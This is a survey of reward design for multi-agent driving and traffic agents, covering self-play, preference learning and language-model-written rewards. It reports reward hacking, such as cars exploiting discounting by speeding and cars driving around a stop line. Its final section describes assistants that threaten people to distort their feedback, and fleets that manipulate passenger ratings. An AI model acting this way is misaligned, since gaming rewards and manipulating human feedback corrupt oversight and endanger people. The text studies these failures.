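In 2025, Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play agents with only three reward terms, for reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. Training took a day on one graphics processor. In 10,000 unseen scenes, nearly all the agents reached their goals, while 0.44% collided, 0.31% left the road and 0.14% ran out of time without doing either. The researchers compare these rates with those of two leading models that imitate recorded human driving, whose agents collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%.

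In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a similar reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then placed one trained car at a time among replays of recorded human traffic. The car caused 213 collisions in 10,000 scenes. In 23% of the collisions, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially.

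The cars drove very fast, cut in front of others and went through narrow gaps. Discounting gave them more reward for arriving early, and they finished their trips in an average of 3.8 seconds. The reward included no penalty for driving too fast for the people around them.

### Safe traffic or realistic traffic?

Simulated drivers need to behave realistically as well as avoid crashes. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a model that imitated human traffic. It cites earlier work in which safety rewards cut the collisions of an imitation-trained driving policy by more than 38% in rare scenarios, but that method planned for a single car and doesn't extend directly to simulating all the traffic in a scene. *RLFTSim* instead based its reward on a standard realism score, and the simulated traffic became more realistic.

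The realism score takes 32 simulated versions of a scene and compares features such as speed, distance to other vehicles and distance to the road edge with the original recording. A single score for 32 versions gives little information about any one of them. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore rewarded each version according to how much the group's score would fall without it, much as a difference reward does for an agent in a team:

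reward for version i = (average score with one version left out) − (score with version i left out)

They decided against rewarding cars for staying close to their recorded paths, because once a simulated car has left its path, swerving back may be the least realistic thing it could do.

Whether to reward safety or realism depends on what the agents are for. A test of an automated car needs some simulated drivers who misjudge gaps, but a car carrying passengers should avoid copying them. High realism does not guarantee safety. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested SMART, a model trained on 52 days of human driving. It had the highest realism score in their tests but caused more than twice as many collisions as their best self-play agents.

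### Conventions that work only among copies

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both move to their own right or both move to their own left, but crash if one moves right and the other left. A reward for arriving safely is the same under both conventions, so copies of one policy can settle on either. A fleet that settles on the left could have a perfect record in self-play and then hit every human driver who moves right.

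Self-play has produced superhuman chess and Go players without teaching them human conventions, because one player's loss is the other's gain and a strong strategy works against any opponent. Driving also requires coordination, and a policy trained only with copies of itself may have no reason to drive on the correct side of the road unless the reward gives it one. Gigaflow used reward shaping to supply part of the human convention, rewarding cars for following the lane's legal direction.

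Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used a small amount of human driving instead. They first trained a network to imitate it, then penalised the self-play policy for differing from that network:

training loss = usual loss + λ · D(human model, policy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows the percentage of test scenes with each outcome.

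| Training | Collisions among copies | Collisions in human replays | At-fault collisions in replays | Off-road in replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Self-play with 3 hours of human data | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| SMART, 52 days of human data | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Adding thirty minutes of human data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. The most serious collisions, with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour, fell from about 50 to about one per 10,000 scenes. The cars trained with human data also kept longer gaps and took an average of 6.4 seconds to arrive. However, they left the road about twice as often in the replays as cars trained by self-play alone, and in the 200 most difficult scenes they still caused collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases.

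The human drivers in these tests were recordings, so they could not respond to the policy's car by braking, hesitating or taking advantage of its caution. The results show that the policy fits better into recorded traffic, but real drivers could behave quite differently around it.

*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a large model trained on human driving as the reference. *TerraZero* (2026) objects that this requires designers to maintain a second model, and that keeping a policy close to recorded driving stops it from exploring freely beyond what people did. The second objection matters most where human driving is dangerous, because a policy that stays close to typical behaviour may also copy typical mistakes. However, the self-play agents with human data performed much better than the imitation networks that guided them.

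### Which ingredients have researchers tested?

These systems have several things in common, but the evidence for each is uneven. The three-term agents and CaRL were rewarded mainly for outcomes, with few hints about how to drive. Gigaflow fits this description less well because its reward includes lane-following terms, and PHASE, the motorway simulator with cars and trucks, also used several shaping terms. The direct test compared the Roach and route-completion rewards. It involved only one learning car and gave opposite results at the two batch sizes. The two rewards also differ in how they combine terms, so the test doesn't show that having fewer terms caused the difference in results.

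The evidence that large amounts of experience help is stronger. At several stages of training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested their policy on a highway where an obstruction forced all traffic into one lane. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 1 billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, every car got through. CaRL's score rose from 31 to 64 when Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 300 million steps, although they also used a batch 16 times larger.

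*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise reports that systems that drive from images improve steadily with more experience. But more training does not reliably make up for a faulty reward. In traffic experiments by Pan and colleagues, more capable agents sometimes did worse on the true reward.

Researchers have only partly tested whether varied co-players make driving safer. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues retrained Gigaflow's policy without the random reward weights that made its co-players vary, using about 30% of the full training compute. They judged the policy by its combined shortfall on three benchmarks, which reflects slow progress and discomfort as well as crashes, so the test does not isolate the effect on safety.

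Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues trained some agents only against recorded human traffic. These agents caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay scenes, fewer than the self-play agents did. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% of scenes. This suggests that agents cope best with the kind of partner they trained with. The results don't show how much variety a fleet needs before it can cope with real people.

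None of these studies tested the effect of removing separate safety metrics. Such metrics are plausibly useful because they can reveal faults that the reward misses. When the Tartu cars drove around the stop line, CARLA's own rules recorded a red-light violation that the cars' reward did not, and the researchers found the loophole by watching the recordings.

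## Do rewards learned from people or written by language models avoid these failures?

A designer who can't write a good reward formula may still recognise good driving. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward function that would explain recordings of skilled behaviour, called demonstrations. Preference learning fits a reward function to people's judgements of which of two recordings is better. More recently, researchers have used language models to make these comparisons or to write the reward formula.

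### Inferring rewards from demonstrations

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any recorded behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Researchers therefore add an assumption, usually that experts choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λQ), where Q is the return the expert can expect after taking it, and a larger λ means fewer mistakes. Under this assumption, the all-zero reward fits only an expert who acts at random.

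Several agents make the problem harder because each one's behaviour depends on the others'. Suppose every recording of a motorway merge shows the through-lane car opening a gap and the ramp car merging. The through-lane driver may value helping, or may selfishly open the gap only to avoid a crash. Both explanations fit the recordings, which never show what the driver would do if the ramp car hesitated. A fleet trained on the helpful reward would still open a gap in that case, while a fleet trained on the selfish reward would drive on.

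Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, simplify the problem by averaging over the other agents. Their algorithm, MAMQL, learns a critic for each agent i:

Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = average of Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) over the other agents' likely actions a₋ᵢ

It adjusts the critics until the actions they favour match the demonstrations. It then works backwards to a reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next:

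R̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ) − γ·(average value of the next state)

As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, each agent now faces an ordinary single-agent problem. But R̄ᵢ is an average, and different rewards can have the same average. Suppose through-lane cars open a gap 90% of the time. A reward of 10 for merging with a gap and −100 for merging without one averages −1. So does a reward of −1 in both cases, which has no crash penalty. MAMQL trains another network to produce a full reward that matches the averages, but the averages alone do not determine which of these two it should produce.

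The researchers tested MAMQL on a gem-collecting game, a kitchen where two cooks make soup, and a simulated junction with four cars. The table gives average scores. IQ-Learn is an earlier single-agent method, which they also extended to account for every agent's actions.

| Method | Gems | Kitchen | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, extended | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
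| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| MA-AIRL, an earlier multi-agent method | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

At the junction, a car earned 2 points for arriving and lost 4 for a collision, which ended the episode. MAMQL almost matched the expert, but the expert was not especially safe. If the scores are averages per car and each crash involved two cars, the expert crashed in about 7–9% of episodes. If they are totals for all four cars, it crashed far more often. An algorithm that fits an expert's behaviour well will also reproduce the expert's faults.

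The experts were also programs, which the researchers had trained on hand-written rewards or taken from earlier work. Haynam and colleagues acknowledge that people may make systematic mistakes that the exp(λQ) formula does not describe. The experiment shows that the method can recover behaviour when its assumptions roughly hold, but it does not show whether anyone could recover a safe reward from recordings of human traffic.

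### Learning from comparisons

People without driving expertise to demonstrate can still say which of two recordings they prefer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (Cao, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2023), a neural network r learns to score traffic scenes from such choices. If people prefer scene S₁ to scene S₂, the training loss is

−log σ(r(S₁) − r(S₂))

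where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. If the preferred scene scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 points lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training therefore pushes the preferred scene's score up and the other's down.

The loss depends only on differences in total reward between clips, so comparing clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's zero point. This matters when a crash ends the episode. Suppose a safe trip earns 0.1 points at each of 100 steps, for a total of 10, and a car that crashes halfway earns 5 and loses 10, for a total of −5. Subtracting 0.5 from every step leaves all the equal-length comparisons unchanged, but the safe trip now totals −40 and the crash −30, so the car gets more reward by crashing early. A reward that predicts every human judgement correctly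 can still make crashing more rewarding than driving safely, unless the designer sets the zero point in some other way or continues the episode after a crash.

Cao and colleagues wanted simulated traffic to look more realistic. They generated five versions of each of 500 recorded scenes with an existing traffic model and asked people to pick the most realistic version, or to reject all five, in which case the original recording counted as the preferred version. They retrained the model on a mixture of its usual objective and a reward learned from these choices. With the model set to avoid collisions, the share of vehicles that collided or left the road fell from 27.1% to 5.4%. The same reward improved two other traffic models, though by less.

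When the researchers steered vehicles towards set destinations, fewer vehicles failed, but their acceleration and braking matched real recordings less closely. The reward network also showed signs of overfitting. Beyond about 200 training examples, its accuracy stopped improving and varied more between runs, so the researchers used the version trained on 200.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd judgements directly with a hand-written driving reward. About 100 paid workers with no background in reinforcement learning compared clips from a range of tasks, including three driving tasks. Yuan and colleagues gave the workers worked examples and discarded labels from those who did badly on clips that experts had already judged. With both measures, the workers' agreement with experts reached 98% in a check on the left-turn task.

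The hand-written reward combined eight factors. The researchers also used it to generate artificial comparisons, to see how much information is lost when a reward is reduced to a series of choices. The table shows the trained car's success rate, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Artificial comparisons | Crowd comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
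| Left turn across traffic | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Another car cuts in | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The averages for the crowd and the hand-written reward are almost equal, but only because the crowd's large gain on left turns offsets its losses on the other two tasks. Yuan and colleagues report that the crowd-trained car was more conservative and followed the rules better. Artificial comparisons did worse than the formula that produced them on every task, most clearly when cruising, so the crowd must have added something on left turns that the formula lacked. With either reward, the car still fails three times in ten, which is far from safe.

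### Judging one agent at a time

Comparing recordings of a whole team is harder. If one car opens a gap skilfully in the first clip while another tailgates, and the two swap roles in the second, a person has no good way to choose between the clips. Even when the choice is clear, the credit-assignment problem remains, because the label doesn't show which car's driving led to the choice.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its own teacher, an evaluator who compares clips based only on that agent's contribution. The method, MAGPIE, fits a separate reward to each teacher's choices with the same kind of loss, then trains the team on the sum of these rewards. Teachers keep comparing new clips as the agents improve. Separate teachers suit heterogeneous agents because no one has to judge whether a truck drove better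 than a car.

Mu and colleagues prove that a policy that maximises the summed reward is a Nash equilibrium for the team's true reward. The proof relies on two strong assumptions:

- A teacher prefers a change in one agent's behaviour exactly when it raises the team's expected return.
- If a change benefits one agent, the other agents together lose less than that agent gains.

The first assumption means that the teachers' preferences are factored. A difference reward is factored by construction, but here that depends on the teachers, and the preferences of a passenger who simply likes arriving early would not be factored. Even if both assumptions hold, the result is only an equilibrium, so the team may still settle on the worse of two conventions.

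The theory also shows how errors build up. If each agent's learned reward is wrong by at most e at any step, an agent might still gain up to

2ne/(1 − γ)

by changing its policy, where n is the number of agents. With γ = 0.99 and an error of just 0.01, the limit is 6 points for three agents and 100 for fifty. Actual gains could be much smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as a fleet grows.

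In three small coordination games and a simulated phone factory, MAGPIE performed about as well as the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. Its performance also held up when one game was expanded from three agents to six. But the comparisons it learned from came from hand-written scoring rules, not people. In the factory, for example, the rules rewarded completed phones and penalised overflowing buffers, much as the true reward did. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can convey the information in a good hand-written rule, but it doesn't show that they remove the need for one.

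MAGPIE also beat methods that learn from judgements of the whole team, but Mu and colleagues gave those methods a random label whenever the individual teachers disagreed, to imitate an overwhelmed human judge. People may well struggle with such cases, but the size of MAGPIE's advantage depends on how often they would actually guess.

### Rewards written as code

A language model can write a reward function from a description of the task. In the usual procedure, the model writes several candidates, a learning algorithm trains an agent on each, a person or a program inspects the results, and the model revises the best candidate.

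Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, applied this loop to multi-car races in a realistic racing game:

1. GPT-4o writes a set of reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms, and chooses the weights.
2. A filter discards candidates that disagree with earlier judgements. A reward that agrees with 80 out of 100 past comparisons scores (2 × 80 − 100)/100 = 0.6, and only the highest-scoring candidates go on to training.
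3. A learning algorithm trains a car on each remaining candidate.
4. GPT-4.1 compares the cars in pairs, using video and driving data, and the system ranks them.
5. A person watches the best car and comments on its driving. GPT-4o uses the comments to write the next set.

The researchers report that this produced cars competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing program whose reward had taken experts a long time to refine. They tested one type of car on one track, and one of them gave the feedback. Someone had also ensured that the variables given to the language model had clear names and comments. Both language models are now old, so current ones may need less help.

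The loop automates the trial and error that Knox and colleagues found in published driving research, and it has the same weaknesses, especially because each candidate trained for only a fifth as long as the final car. But the system has an advantage over a designer working alone, because it keeps a record of past judgements and checks each new formula against them.

### Assigning credit with a language model

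Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, used language models to give each agent its own learning signal. The model receives a description of the team's goal and two successive situations, with one agent labelled "ego" and the rest "teammates", and judges whether the ego agent's action helped the team. A network trained on these judgments scores each situation, and the agent's reward is the rise in its score from one step to the next.

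When the language model is unsure and gives conflicting answers to repeated questions about the same pair of situations, the network learns similar scores for both, and the reward shrinks towards zero. Inconsistent answers therefore produce weak rewards instead of misleading ones, but mistakes that the model repeats still distort the reward.

The reward resembles potential-based shaping, but the proof that shaping preserves a game's equilibria doesn't fully cover it. The formula leaves out the discount factor, and an agent that stays still always gets zero, even if its teammates' movements have changed its score.

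Lin and colleagues tested three tasks with two to five agents. In one task, two agents had to press separate switches to unlock a door. With rankings from GPT-4o, the agents learned the best solution within 250,000 steps, faster than agents trained on the team reward or on simple hand-written individual rewards. Rankings from a small 8-billion-parameter model failed on this task but worked on the other two. GPT-4o did less well on a task in which five pistons push a ball, apparently because it got the physics wrong. QMIX and VDN, two standard methods for dividing up a team reward, improved much faster after several hundred thousand steps, but the main comparison ended before then.

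For the door task, the researchers told the language model to assume that the teammate would always take the best action, which stopped the agents from hesitating over which switch to choose. The same instruction could be dangerous on a road, because a car rewarded for acting as if everyone else will drive well has less incentive to guard against a driver who doesn't.

### A learned reward for traffic lights

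The most extensive traffic test of these ideas is *C2T* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which each agent controls the lights at one junction. The researchers turned simulator data into short, standardised captions listing queues, delays, harsh braking and times to collision. A language model read pairs of captions and chose the better traffic state, and a small network learned a reward from its choices. These steps were finished before the agents began training, so the system made no language-model calls afterwards.

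The learned reward did not replace the hand-written one, which was based on congestion. The two were added together, subject to a safety mask:

reward = hand-written reward + λ·m·(learned reward) − κ·(1 − m)

The mask m is 1 if times to collision are long enough, the car nearest the stop line is not accelerating or braking too hard, and there is no sign that someone will run the red light. Otherwise m is 0, so the agent loses the learned reward and receives a penalty κ. People set all these thresholds by hand.

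In simulations based on Jinan and Hangzhou, average travel times were 8–10% lower than with the comparison method, and on a New York network with 196 junctions they were 7.5% lower. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also report longer times to collision and less harsh braking. When they removed the learned reward, most of the improvement disappeared.

The researchers report that removing the mask slightly improved travel and waiting times but shortened times to collision and made harsh braking more common. The language model had seen those safety measures in the captions, but without the mask, the reward learned from its choices still traded some safety for speed.

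The mask is also weaker than a constraint. It doesn't forbid any action. The system rescales each part of the reward by its own average and spread before adding the parts up, which cancels out the size of the fixed penalty κ, so doubling κ would change almost nothing. The system then caps the rescaled values, which limits how much any single dangerous moment can count.

### Is hand-written reward design nearly obsolete?

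Su and colleagues argue in a position paper that manual reward engineering is "approaching obsolescence". They expect designers to describe goals in ordinary language, and language models to turn those descriptions into rewards and revise the rewards as the agents change.

Their main evidence is EUREKA, a system in which GPT-4 wrote rewards for 29 simulated robotics tasks. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, by an average of 52%. They also cite CARD, which uses a language model instead of a person to judge the resulting behaviour. These results are impressive but come mainly from single agents, such as a robot hand learning to spin a pen, which have no other learners to exploit or endanger. Su and colleagues acknowledge that direct multi-agent demonstrations are limited.

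They also concede that a language model may write a plausible reward that encourages dangerous behaviour, and they suggest requiring human approval where safety is critical. They add that an instruction such as "agents should cooperate" could mean sharing resources, keeping out of each other's way or actively helping, and that different models may turn it into quite different formulas. They also acknowledge that most demonstrations involve only two to ten agents. *C2T* has since used many more, but it kept a hand-written reward and a hand-set mask.

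Su and colleagues propose five experiments to test their claims, including one with up to 50 agents, but had not run them. One proposal shows why ordinary language doesn't remove the hardest choice. Partway through training, the designer announces that "safety is now paramount", and the experiment's target reward becomes

0.3·speed + 0.7·safety

Under this formula, gaining 3 units of speed more than makes up for losing 1 unit of safety, since 0.9 is more than 0.7. Few people would say that this treats safety as paramount. The sentence doesn't specify how much speed is worth a unit of safety, so a person or a language model has to decide. If the language model decides, the designer may not notice that there was a choice to make.

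The case for using language models as assistants is much stronger. They can write and test far more reward formulas than a person can, and the Gran Turismo results suggest that they can save experts a lot of work. Su and colleagues themselves expect engineers to shift towards refining what the models produce. Better models will probably make fewer coding errors, but they still can't get a trade-off from an instruction that doesn't contain one.

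### Learned rewards are still proxies

A learned reward predicts what people or a language model would say about the situations in its training data. Agents trained on it look for high scores, which may lie in situations nobody has judged. Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern with correlated proxies, and learning the proxy from people does not prevent it. Cao and colleagues kept the traffic model's original objective alongside the learned reward, partly to stop the model from overfitting to the reward. MAGPIE regularly adds new comparisons, which also helps because teachers see what the agents are doing now. This works only if a teacher can recognise the problem in a short clip, and a ramp car that waits for three seconds looks much the same whether it will wait for five seconds or ten minutes.

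Most of these methods also produce a single number. MAGPIE adds up the agents' rewards, so small gains for many cars can still outweigh serious harm to one truck. People can't set a limit on average conflicts by comparing clips either, because no single clip shows whether the average is within the limit. Yuan and colleagues tried a partial alternative with a simulated walking robot. People compared clips separately for speed, stride, height and other attributes, and the trained robot could adjust its behaviour when the researchers changed the targets. A similar method for driving could keep safety separate from progress, but someone would still have to choose the targets.

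### Influencing other agents' feedback

When people's reactions determine an agent's reward, other agents may gain by changing those reactions. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with an invented vaccine game. There are two teams, each with a person and an AI assistant who share a reward:

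R = θN₁ + (1 − θ)N₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of two types of vaccine produced, and θ is how much the person on that team values the first type. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. The assistants don't know θ and have to infer it from what people say.

One team's assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. If the threat is credible, the person on the other team does best to give in and hide their true preference. Their own assistant then learns the wrong reward and works towards the first team's goal, even though nobody has altered its software or learning algorithm.

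Ward and colleagues propose having assistants assume that people's values are similar, so that each person's choices give evidence about the other's values. In the game, they assume that the two values of θ differ by at most 1/18, so if the people prefer different types, both values must be within 1/18 of one half. Even at the edge of that range, where θ = 5/9, making 90 of the preferred type is worth 90 × 5/9 = 50, the same as making 50 of each. The first assistant can therefore learn from the other person's honest answer that it should make both types, which gives it a reason to listen instead of making threats.

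The remedy is fragile because an assistant already certain of its own reward learns nothing more by listening, and influencing the other person may be worth more than observing them. The assumption may also be false, or may lead an assistant to interrogate people for information. The paper gives a worked example rather than an experiment, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how often agents would discover it.

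The same incentive could arise between two competing fleets without any explicit threat. Suppose one fleet learns its reward from passengers' ratings, and the other is rewarded for its own speed. If the second fleet's cars brake sharply in front of first-fleet cars that refuse to yield, the passengers in those cars will have uncomfortable rides and give low ratings. The first fleet will learn that its passengers prefer yielding, and the second will travel faster. The second fleet could learn this tactic only if its training lasted long enough to include the first fleet's response. Its reward formula would not include passengers or ratings, and the first fleet's designers would see only that their customers seemed to prefer a more timid car.
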